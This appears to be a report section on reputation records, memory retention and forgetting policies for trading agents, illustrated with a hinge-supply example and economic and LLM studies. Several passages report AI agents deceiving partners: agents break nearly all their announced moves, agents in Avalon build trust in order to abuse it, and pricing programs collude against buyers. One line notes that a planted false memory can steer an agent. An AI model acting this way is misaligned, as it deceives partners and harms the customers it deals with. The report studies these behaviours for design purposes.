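Suppose the hinge supplier serves 100 buyers, one at random each week. If it cheats the furniture maker, it gains 2 points. Even if the furniture maker then defects on it forever, the supplier loses 2 points only in the weeks when the two meet again. That punishment deters the supplier only if it expects to meet the furniture maker at least once more, which takes another 100 weeks on average. If all 100 buyers learned of the cheating and responded the same way, the supplier would need to expect only one more week of trade to be deterred.

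The furniture maker can use its own log of the supplier (private memory), a record that many buyers can read (a shared record), or what it has learned from all its past suppliers (a general expectation). Private memory can be enough to sustain cooperation in a small group, because a cheated player can defect on its next partner, who does the same, until the defections reach the original cheater. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) cites proofs that small communities can cooperate without any information about others' histories, but notes that large ones need some of this information.

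If a buyer relies only on a general expectation of how suppliers behave, each supplier has almost no reason to behave well, because one late delivery hardly changes the average for a hundred suppliers. But the buyer has no other information when it meets a supplier that nobody knows.

### The same name with a different model

If the supplier replaces the model behind its sales agent but keeps the agent's name and account, the buyer's log still describes the old agent.

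The harm this does depends on whether the new model is more or less punctual than the old one. If the new model is late every second time, a buyer that tolerates 3 late deliveries in the last 52, with one already on record, notices by the fifth delivery. A buyer that tolerates 1 late delivery in the last 10, with none on record, notices by the third. If instead the old model was late every second time and the new one is always punctual, the buyer with the short record accepts the new model after seven or eight deliveries. The buyer with the long record accepts it only after 45 or 46, and so punishes it for most of a year for the old model's lateness.

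A general expectation doesn't become outdated in this way. Suppose nine in ten of the buyer's past suppliers were honest and late 2% of the time, and the rest cut corners and were late 10% of the time. After the change, the first delivery comes late. A buyer that starts over from its general expectation puts the odds that the supplier is honest at 9 to 5. A buyer that still relies on its log, which shows one late delivery in 52 before the change, puts them at about 28 to 1. The log is still good evidence if punctuality depends on the factory and the trucks, but much weaker evidence if it depends on what the sales agent promises.

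Records of broken promises are a particular problem when the model behind a name can change. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their moves before making them, in six games of ten rounds. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally and each ordered a cheap or an expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements and Llama-4-Maverick 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents ended up ordering expensive meals, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. If one of these models replaced the other under the same name, the note "breaks nearly all its promises" would still be accurate, even though the behaviour had reversed.

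When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. They report that this led to payoff gaps of up to 5 points, which appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Experience within a game didn't correct the misunderstanding, so a buyer may need to test a new model's promises instead of waiting for the log to show whether it keeps them.

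A shared record can reveal a change much faster if it includes dates. Suppose the supplier now delivers to all 100 buyers every week, and the new model is late 10% of the time instead of 2%. In the first week, about 10 deliveries are late instead of 2, which is hard to miss. But if buyers see only the average for the past year, they see it rise from 2.0% to about 2.2%. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* mentions this problem on the review site Yelp, where most consumers would need a lot of time to find the exact date of each rating.

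### What a shared record has to contain

If the furniture maker pays a cheating supplier late as punishment, other suppliers may see only that it paid late. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) worked out when this matters. In their model, a very large population plays prisoner's dilemmas with random partners, and newcomers replace players who leave at random. When two players meet, each sees only the other's record. A first-order record depends only on the player's own moves, while a second-order record also includes what each partner did to that player.

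With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, first-order records fail. Suppose a buyer meets a supplier whose bad record means that it will defect. The buyer gains 1 point by defecting too, and would gain 2 by cheating a good supplier. Either defection damages the buyer's record equally, because the record doesn't show whom the buyer defected on. If the damage is large enough to stop the buyer from cheating a good supplier, it reduces the buyer's future payoffs by more than 2 points, so the buyer won't accept it to gain 1 point by punishing a bad supplier. Since nobody punishes bad suppliers, a bad record has no consequences and everyone defects.

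The general condition depends on two numbers. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l = (P − S)/(R − P). If g is at least as large as l, constant defection is the only strict equilibrium with first-order records. "Strict" means that every player does worse by departing from its strategy. If l is larger, cooperation also requires either g < 1 or l > g + g²:

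| T, R, P, S | g | l | Cooperation with first-order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Any donation game | c/(b − c) | c/(b − c) | No |
| 4, 3, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 6, 3, 1, −3 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| 5, 3, 1, −4 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |

"Yes" means that nearly everyone can cooperate if players stay long enough and records contain few errors. The last three rows also assume that two partners never settle for a pair of moves when another stable pair would be better for both. First-order records therefore work best when a player loses a lot by being cheated and gains little by cheating.

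Even then, cooperation depends on how players use the record. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), by the same three economists, studies a count of each player's defections. Two players cooperate if both counts are below a limit. If the limit is low, errors eventually give almost everyone a bad record, but if it is high, players with clean records can defect for a while without consequences. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this rule allows at most about 71% of players to cooperate in the long run when lives are long and errors are rare.

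Second-order records can support cooperation in all five rows. In the strategy that Clark and colleagues use, players start in good standing, and two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. A player stays in good standing until its record shows a round in which one side cooperated and the other defected. It then returns to good standing after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection. Like the all-or-none strategies, this rule depends only on whether the two moves matched.

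The rule has two drawbacks for a real market. First, a buyer that pays on time and gets cheated falls into bad standing along with the cheat, because their moves differed. Second, a punishment counts as justified only if the other side defects in the same round. If the supplier admits its fault and delivers on time while the buyer withholds payment, the buyer's record looks like a cheat's. Other suppliers would also need to know the supplier's standing at the time to recognise this punishment as justified.

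According to Clark and colleagues, eBay and Amazon Marketplace have first-order systems, while Airbnb users can also look up the feedback that a partner left about others. First-order records are much more useful when players can refuse to deal. Refusing hurts a cheat, but players aren't tempted to refuse an honest partner, because both sides would lose a beneficial trade. The record can therefore leave out refusals and count only defections. The furniture maker can punish a supplier by ordering elsewhere, without anyone mistaking this for cheating.

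Shared records also depend on truthful reports. Clark and colleagues point out that a player has no reason to lie about its partner if the report doesn't affect its own record, but they leave open how to get reliable information about the context. Fear of retaliation can also keep people from reporting. The founder of eBay once urged users to give others negative feedback when it was warranted, apparently because users worried about getting it in return.

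### Whitewashing and the newcomer's dues

A supplier with a bad record can close its account and open another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how much this whitewashing harms everyone else. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and its partner gets −1. Players meet at random and can see everyone's full history, and a fraction α of them leaves and is replaced each round.

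If nobody can change names, players can defect for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This keeps cooperation close to complete even when players make occasional mistakes. If players can change names freely, this threat doesn't work, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be treated well. Players could all agree to defect forever after anyone defects once, but then one mistake would end cooperation for the whole market.

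Treating newcomers badly can deter players from cheating and then changing their names. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying dues". A cheat gains 1 point but loses 2 whenever an established player defects against it under its new name. If players rarely leave, defecting against newcomers about half the time is therefore enough to deter cheating. If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to defect about 58% of the time.

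Honest newcomers pay as well, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Dues cost the newcomer 2 points and give the established player only 1, so part of the value is lost. The average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

This is 0.995 if 1% of players are new each round, 0.947 if 10% are, and 0.857 if 25% are. Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes. The loss is modest in a stable market and larger in one where most participants are new.

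An entry fee also discourages whitewashing, and it wastes nothing if the market returns the money to its participants. But a fee high enough to deter a rich firm may keep out a small one. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per market. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Others then know that the holder can't come back with a second such identifier, but they don't learn who the holder is.

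### Agents with disposable identities

These methods assume that each participant is one person or firm, but a firm can run a thousand copies of an agent and give each its own account. A once-only identifier for software therefore has to belong to the person or firm responsible for it. Otherwise, a banned agent can return as an identical copy.

Some designs make new identities very easy to get. In a proposal called *The Agent Economy* (2026), an agent can create its own cryptographic identifier when it starts up and begin trading immediately. It has no credit at first and earns a separate reputation for each kind of task. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of agent identity and related systems, argues that easily created identifiers make whitewashing "strictly cheaper than maintaining a good reputation" unless identities are persistent. That claim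 is too strong, because dues for newcomers can discourage whitewashing even when creating a new name is free. However, those dues also fall on every honest new agent, and there may be many of them.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8004, a current scheme that its developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025. It has an identity registry that gives each agent a lasting token, a reputation registry where clients leave public feedback, and a validation registry for evidence such as cryptographic proofs. The scheme doesn't prescribe how to combine the feedback into a score. The token identifies an agent within the system but not necessarily the person or firm behind it. Because the token stays with the account, an operator could presumably replace the model and keep the reputation.

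Gatta and colleagues also examine when an agent would rather exploit its reputation than keep it. A good reputation brings in more business, so the agent has more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 in orders, earns a 5% fee, could steal 60% of the money and would need $500 to re-establish itself. Ignoring other costs, it gets $500 by being honest this round and $5,500 by stealing, so honesty is worthwhile only if keeping its reputation brings in enough future income to make up the difference.

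The market can also require a stake, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In this example, a stake of half the order value, $5,000, would make the two immediate payoffs equal. But a stake ties up an honest agent's money too, which makes honest work less profitable.

An agent that cheats may not need a new name. In one version of the model, cheating lowers its average score but it keeps its long track record, whereas it would lose both by changing its name. A record that averages over many years may therefore do little to deter a supplier from building a reputation with a careful model and then switching to a cheap, careless one.

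### How language models treat changing partners

*CoopEval* compares several ways of supporting cooperation among language models. Its six test agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They were told to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. The researchers ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

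Under repetition, agents kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round and agents saw the new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version added what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, and so on. In both arrangements, there was an 80% chance of another round. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 simulated steps in which better-scoring models became more common.

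| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed, even though agents could see how each new partner had behaved. In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation. The fuller record didn't help, although it should make justified punishment easier to recognise. Its score was lower, but by less than the uncertainty reported for either score. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, shorter histories went with better results under reputation and made no difference under repetition. Clark and colleagues show what information a record needs if players use it well, but these models apparently didn't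 use their records well.

The models also did the opposite of what Friedman and Resnick recommend for treating newcomers. They cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had cooperated in the last round. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. If agents could change their names in such a market, a cheat would have a strong incentive to do so. However, partners without a history appear at the start of a game, so a general decline in cooperation over time might explain part of the difference.

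*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), in which people cooperated much less with changing partners, also tested five small open models over 100 rounds. With a fixed partner, the models saw the history of the game. In the other condition, the models were told in the prompt that their partner would change, saw no partner's history, and played against an agent with no memory. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, while Phi-mini-MoE's rose from 28% to 50%.

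This tests general expectations more than reputation, because the models had no record of the partner. It also changed both whether the partner stayed the same and whether the model could see a history, so the increase for Phi might come from not seeing past defections rather than from its expectations about strangers.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied reputation in Avalon, a game in which a good team tries to complete missions while secret evil players sabotage them. Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games under fixed names, with new random roles each time. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about the other players, which they could read in later games.

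By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions of the five players, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana took part in 150 approved missions, 46% more than Bob and Eve, who took part in 103. Not counting the times players chose themselves, the difference was 38%.

Yet all five players were the same model, and their earlier roles didn't affect their next ones. The notes called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil, so a good reputation may partly reflect luck with earlier roles. The study doesn't report mission counts for games without memory, and the agents may have preferred certain names or positions at the table regardless of the notes. If the notes did cause the difference, the agents trusted a name because of conduct that barely helped predict the player's next role.

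Some agents saw the problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player was now evil. A note on how Bob plays in each role could still be useful, because the same model plays Bob in every game. Even such a note could become outdated for the supplier, whose model changes while its role stays the same.

Memory may have helped the good team somewhat. In a separate comparison with 5 to 10 players, the evil team won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Evil players also built trust in order to abuse it, letting early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 low-effort games in the other sets.

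### Contracts and mediators as alternatives

If contracts work better than reputation, a firm might do better to write good contracts than to keep records of its partners. A contract can change the payoffs of a single game. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 3 points, the defector ends up with 2 and the partner with 3. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither needs to know anything about the other's past.

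A mediator achieves something similar by choosing the players' moves for them. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns a player less than defecting. This also works with a partner whose model has recently changed.

In *CoopEval*, the agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on them. The main weakness of mediation was that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Contracts were harder to write in some games than in others. In the trust game, Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, but the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

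The experiment also made contracts easier to enforce than they are in practice, because the game always recorded moves correctly and made payments automatically. A contract for hinges can set a penalty for late or defective deliveries, but someone has to decide whether the penalty applies and then collect the money. The contract may also leave out things that matter, such as whether the supplier warns the buyer of a delay. For those, the buyer still depends on the supplier's interest in future business.

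When a third party enforces a contract, some of what an agent needs to remember is also about that party instead of its partner. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The furniture maker needs to remember less about the supplier, but it has to know whether the evaluator is reliable and whether the same people still run it.

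## What to keep, for how long, and when to erase it

The furniture maker's record of its hinge supplier covers only 52 deliveries, but designers can store it in very different ways. Suppose delivery 16 came nine days late, and the supplier later paid the agreed penalty. Delivery 42 came on time, but a tenth of the hinges were bent, and the supplier still owes a refund. The other 50 deliveries were fine.

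### One record under six policies

A full log records every dealing and its date. A fixed window keeps the last n dealings and deletes the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

With fading weights, a fault counts for less as it ages. If the half-life is h dealings, a fault from a dealings ago has a weight of

2^(−a/h)

With a half-life of 10 dealings, a defection keeps 50% of its weight after 10 dealings and 12.5% after 30. The agent can keep just two numbers, a fault score and a total weight, instead of storing the dealings themselves. After each delivery it multiplies both by 0.933, which is 2^(−1/10), and adds 1 to the total weight. If the delivery was faulty, it also adds 1 to the fault score. Dividing the fault score by the total weight gives a fault rate in which recent deliveries count most.

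A running summary is a short text that the model rewrites after each interaction or batch of interactions, discarding the details. Nobody can predict what will survive, because the model selects what to keep at each rewrite.

An agent that records only unsettled disputes adds an entry when a partner breaks an agreement. It deletes the entry once the partner makes up for the breach, for instance by paying a penalty or replacing the goods.

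Designers can also keep two records. The system stores a full log for audits, and a program computes a short working record from that log. The agent sees only the working record when it makes a decision.

The table shows what each policy leaves on record, using a window of 10 and a half-life of 10:

| Policy | After delivery 52 | If delivery 53 is late |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 2 faults in 52, with dates and settlements | 3 faults in 53 |
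| Fixed window | No faults in 10 | 1 fault in 10 |
| Fading weights | Fault rate of 4.0% | Fault rate of 10.6% |
| Running summary | Perhaps "reliable, occasional problems" | Perhaps "repeated problems" |
| Unsettled disputes | Refund for delivery 42 | The refund and the new delay |
| Log plus working record | "1 late, 1 defective in last 52; refund open" | "2 late, 1 defective in last 52; refund and new delay open" |

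The fixed window does badly here. Delivery 42 dropped out of the window when delivery 52 arrived, so the agent no longer has a record that the supplier owes it money.

Fading weights have no such sharp cutoff, and they react quickly. One more late delivery raises the weighted fault rate from 4.0% to 10.6%, while the plain rate in the full log rises only from 3.8% to 5.7%. But the agent can't recover dates from its two numbers, or tell a late delivery from a box of bent hinges.

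An agent that keeps only unsettled disputes preserves the refund claim and does not punish the settled delay twice. But it usually cannot tell a supplier that is late every fifth week and always pays the penalty from one that is never late. That may be acceptable if the penalty covers everything the delays cost.

If designers keep both a full log and a working record, they can later compute a different working record from the log. The working record leaves things out, but everything in it is true, unlike the invented cooperative rounds in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The arrangement works only if the agent can't search the full log while it is deciding. Otherwise, a routine query about the supplier could return the old delay.

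### The shortest record that deters cheating

Suppose the supplier can gain 20 by passing off cheap hinges as good ones, and earns 2 on each honest deal. If it cheats, the buyer goes elsewhere for the next N deals. The supplier also cares less about later profits, and values each deal at 95% of the one before. This 0.95 is its discount factor. Cheating then costs it

2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^N) = 38 × (1 − 0.95^N)

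This comes to 19.5 for 14 deals and 20.4 for 15, so the exclusion must last 15 deals to outweigh the gain of 20. With weekly orders, the buyer has to remember the offence for about three and a half months. The all-or-none threshold comes from the same comparison without a discount factor.

However long the exclusion, the supplier can never lose more than 38, the value of all its future deals with this buyer. If the buyer detects only half of all cheating, the expected loss is at most 19, so even permanent exclusion doesn't deter it:

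| Share of cheating detected | Deals of exclusion needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 60% | 41 |
| 50% | No length is enough |

A buyer that detects half of all cheating would therefore gain more from better inspections than from a longer memory. It could also ask for a contractual penalty. If the supplier has to pay 30 whenever the buyer catches it cheating, excluding it for six deals is enough.

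Slow detection causes a similar problem. If the buyer discovers the bad hinges only after ten more deals, the exclusion must last 42 deals to deter the supplier. If discovery takes 13 deals, no exclusion is long enough. An impatient supplier is also hard to deter, because with a discount factor of 0.9, losing the buyer forever reduces its payoff by only 18.

The calculation so far assumes that the buyer never mistakes an accident for cheating. If 2% of honest deliveries look like cheating, the supplier expects to lose some future deals even if it behaves well. That weakens the threat of losing them, so the exclusion has to last 22 deals. An honest supplier would get about 50 deals between exclusions and miss 22 each time, or 31% of the total. A buyer that can't tell accidents from cheating should therefore look for a milder response.

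After a supplier cheats, a buying agent could, for example, reduce its orders in proportion to the weight it still gives the offence. If that weight halves every 10 deals, the supplier loses a total of 15.6, which is less than it gained by cheating. The half-life would have to be about 16 deals to deter cheating.

It also matters whether the agent measures age in weeks or in dealings. If it remembers "the last 15 dealings with this supplier", the exclusion becomes permanent, because the furniture maker has no new dealings with the supplier while it buys elsewhere, so the old ones never drop out of the window. Counting in weeks avoids this. Instead of a log of all 15 weeks, the agent could store only the earliest date it will order from the supplier again, which deters cheating equally well.

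If the exclusion is too short, the supplier can earn more by cheating repeatedly than by trading honestly. With an exclusion of five deals, it earns 22 from one dishonest deal, sits out five and starts again. It averages 3.7 per deal, counting the five it misses, compared with 2 for honest trade.

A shared record that is too short can lead to a similar cycle. Suppose each new buyer sees only a supplier's last few deals. A supplier that has just cheated may behave well until the bad deal drops out of view, because a clean record will bring it larger orders. Buyers who understand this can safely give it some business until then, even if they know it is dishonest. The buyer who arrives once the record is clean places the largest order and loses the most, and it can't see that earlier buyers were cheated the same way.

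### What happens when a market erases records

Keeping shared records for only a short time can also do good. Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, studied laws that stop lenders from using old defaults. In their model, entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly to pay for risky projects, and lenders can't fully observe what kind of borrower they have or how hard the borrower works. If the law erases defaults, entrepreneurs have less reason to avoid the first one. But *Bankruptcy* (2008), a later version of the paper, explains that once a default is erased, the entrepreneur again has a reputation to protect, and so has more reason to work hard.

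Elul and Gottardi found that some forgetting is best overall if borrowers are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful. No lender would agree to it, so the government has to impose it. The published version, *Personal bankruptcy* (2015), also concludes that regulation is needed.

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models a market in which good sellers sometimes turn bad, bad ones sometimes turn good, and buyers leave honest feedback after each purchase. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. If 40% of sellers are good, a product from an unknown seller is worth 0.8 on average, so nobody will pay enough to cover the seller's cost.

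With unlimited records, almost all trading in this market eventually stops. The chance that a seller has improved since a bad review rises over time but never exceeds the market average of 40%, which is too low for any buyer to take the risk. The seller therefore never gets an opportunity to show that it has changed. Every good seller eventually turns bad and gets such a review.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose deleting good reviews quickly, or never recording them, and keeping bad reviews for a long time but not forever. To see why this can work, suppose 40 of 100 sellers are good, and 30 of the 60 bad ones have visible bad reviews. Of the 70 sellers without a review, 40 are good. A product from one of these 70 is worth 1.14 on average, so buyers will try them and leave new feedback. Now suppose 20 of the good sellers also have visible good reviews. Only 20 of the remaining 50 sellers without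 a review are good, which brings the average value back to 0.8, so nobody tries them.

Elul and Gottardi recommend nearly the opposite: forget defaults and keep successful repayments forever. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo report that this policy would make the market in their model collapse when average quality is low. In Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting affects how hard borrowers work, while in the basic version of Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's, quality changes by itself. A supplier that replaces the model behind its sales agent is closer to Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's case, at least if it didn't choose the new model in order to cheat. When average quality is high, many policies can keep trade going, so the choice matters less.

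The furniture maker could get much of this benefit without deleting anything by placing a small trial order with a supplier that once let it down. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, a buyer never meets the same seller twice, so it pays for the trial while later buyers get the benefit. A firm that expects to order from the supplier again benefits from its own trial.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo also cite a model by V. Bhaskar and Caroline Thomas in which erasing records of defaults helps lenders commit to the best punishment. Once a borrower has defaulted, lenders may be tempted to depart from the punishment they would have chosen in advance. A deletion date fixes when the punishment ends.

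United States federal law makes credit bureaus remove a bankruptcy from a person's credit report after ten years, and most other negative entries after seven. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) studied the effects of this removal using two sets of credit reports, one of which included about 44,000 people who had gone bankrupt. Because the law sets the removal date in advance, a sudden change in credit at that point is unlikely to result from a change in the person's circumstances.

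The removal moved people who already had fairly good credit scores past 19% of the general population on average, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing. New cards began to appear about six months after the removal.

The improvement did not last. By April 1996, people whose bankruptcy entry had been removed scored about 6 points higher than their 1994 scores predicted. By September 1997, they scored about 8 points lower, and they had more debt and more late payments than expected. Musto concludes that removing the information led lenders to extend too much credit. But the study didn't measure how much borrowers benefited from the credit, or whether the prospect of a clean record made people more careful before the ten years were up, so it doesn't refute Elul and Gottardi's argument.

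Erasing records can also harm people who had nothing to erase. In 2017, US credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, credit card limits and card debt both rose by 6% for people who lost such a record. Credit to people who had never had a record shifted away from parts of the market where such records were common. Lenders apparently became more cautious about whole groups when they could no longer identify the risky individuals in them. A buyer that can't see a supplier's record might likewise judge that supplier by suppliers in general.

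The effect of deleting a record also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing a bankruptcy from people's credit reports raised their credit scores and borrowing but had no effect on their employment or earnings. Its explanation is that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, while employers have many other ways to judge applicants. Deleting a supplier's bad reviews would likewise matter less to a buyer that inspects every box.

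The American time limits apply to credit bureaus, which pass information to others. Musto notes that a bank could apparently still refuse someone a card over a 12-year-old bankruptcy in the bank's own records. A shared registry of agents could set a similar limit, but that limit would not affect the logs buyers keep for themselves.

### Facts that have gone out of date

The late delivery in the fourth month remains a fact however many on-time deliveries follow, but "this supplier delivers in five days" stops being true when the supplier changes its schedule. An agent should therefore record each delivery as a new event, but replace the supplier's usual delivery time when it changes.

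Using outdated facts can be worse than having no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learned which tool worked for each task. They then changed which tools worked without telling the agent. Keeping every lesson in use had worked well before the change, but afterward an agent that did so succeeded only 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for one without memory. An agent that withdrew a lesson when new results contradicted it succeeded 95.0% of the time.

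Simple deterministic programs made the choices in these simulations, so the results don't show how a language model would handle the same conflict. In a separate test on changing facts, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the store kept everything and 89.0% when the system withdrew outdated entries. Keeping only the latest value did equally well. In simulations of users' changing preferences, the best memory system did no better overall than having no memory.

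Zhou and colleagues' system estimates how reliable an entry is from s confirmations and f contradictions:

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The system can withdraw an entry when its score falls below 0.3. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to fall that low, so the system also checks recent results and withdraws an entry when about a third or fewer support it. Withdrawn entries move to an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them if the old answer becomes right again.

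The memory products developers use today differ in how they handle replaced facts. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested several approaches on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A store that kept everything and searched by similarity returned an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. This is unsurprising because "Which team does X play for?" matches the old statement about as well as the new one.

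Sorting the two best matches by date reduced the error to about 5%, but the model still received the old version along with the new one. Murshed measured the effect of this by comparing two systems that put the same statement first for every question, but only one of them also passed on outdated versions. When the two models reading the results were not given dates, the outdated versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

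A system can have trouble recognising that a new statement replaces an old one. One system that matched full names returned the current fact for 97% of questions, but only 17% when later statements used short forms such as a surname. The furniture maker could avoid this problem by filing everything under the supplier's account number.

Murshed also ran three memory systems that developers can add to their agents. Graphiti marks replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the mark. LangMem updates its entries and lets a model decide what to keep. Mem0 can add, update and delete entries. Claude Code limits the notes it loads at the start of a session by length, not by age or by whether a dispute is still open. A designer who wants an old entry to expire, or an open refund claim to stay visible, should therefore test whether the product does this.

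Overwriting a fact removes the outdated version, but the agent then can't undo a mistaken update, as *MoM* (2026) points out. For example, if it reads a quote for brass hinges as the new price of steel ones and overwrites the steel price, it needs another source to recover the correct price. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem. It removes the old fact from working memory, links it to its replacement, and keeps the original observations in the store.

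*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing replaced values before the search brought errors close to zero in its tests. An ordinary retrieval system that had to answer used the replaced value for 15% to 40% of the questions, depending on the kind of change. When it could decline, it made fewer such errors, partly because it often gave no answer.

Even an agent that notices a change may not act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which a later event made an earlier memory invalid without an explicit correction. Models that recognised the memory was outdated did not always apply the new information, and questions based on the old fact often misled them. For example, an agent may know that a supplier's factory has moved and still use the old travel time.

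Research has paid less attention to these problems than to building up memories in the first place. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they cover, and a work could count under several headings:

| Operation | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 |
| Writing | 200 |
| Auditing | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back changes | 27 |

None of the 435 works in the survey reports how often an agent recovers from corrupted memory or what resources recovery takes. Most of the survey's searches targeted work on control and recovery, so its counts may overstate how much of the field such work makes up. According to the survey, someone can also plant a false memory in an ordinary interaction that influences the agent much later.

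### Personal data and requests to forget

Most of the hinge supplier's record is about a company, but some of it may be about people, such as a driver's name or an email from a sales manager. In the European Union, the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows firms to keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. The regulation sets no general number of years, so the firm has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

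People also have a right to erasure, which lets them ask a firm to delete their data if, for instance, the firm no longer needs it for its original purpose. The firm can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. An open refund is therefore a much better reason to keep a sales manager's emails than the chance that they might be useful one day.

These rules complicate keeping a full log for audits. Moving an entry to an archive changes what the agent sees, but the firm still stores the data. To erase it, the firm also has to find the copies in summaries, search indexes and notes. Erasure is easier if the delivery log contains only the supplier's account number and the names are in a separate file. The firm can then delete a person's details and still know that delivery 16 was late. The remaining record may still count as personal data if the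 supplier is one self-employed person.

Asking an agent to forget something does not reliably delete it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that such requests changed nothing in most memory systems. A basic retrieval system stored the request like any other message, and SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. Mem0 can change its entries, but with the model GPT-5.6-Luna it got an effectiveness score of only 8.5. When it failed, it usually repeated the information it was supposed to forget.

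Some systems deleted too much. LangMem, for example, removed facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. Requests to forget a whole subject or period were the hardest, because the system had to find many separate entries. For a legal deletion request, a firm would do better to delete the data directly in its databases and check that the agent can no longer retrieve it.

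### Memory and collusion

So far, cooperation has been something to encourage, but two sellers can also cooperate against their customers. Suppose two firms make the same hinges for $6 a box, and buyers need 200 boxes a week. At equal prices each firm sells 100 boxes, and a cheaper firm sells all 200:

| Prices | Each firm's weekly profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $400 |
| One charges $9, the other $10 | $600 for the cheaper firm, nothing for the other |
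| Both charge $7 | $100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 counts as cooperation. A firm that cuts its price to $9 gains $200 that week. If its rival responds by charging $7 the next week, the first firm can earn only about $100 instead of $400, so the price cut doesn't pay. The two firms can keep the price at $10, and buyers pay $600 a week more than they would at $7.

As with tit-for-tat, one round of memory is enough to make the threat work. Forgiveness also helps because it lets the firms return to the high price after an accidental cut instead of fighting a long price war.

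Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can learn to collude. Their programs set prices in a simulated market and learned from experience which prices earned most. In the basic version, they remembered only the previous period's prices. Without communicating, they learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

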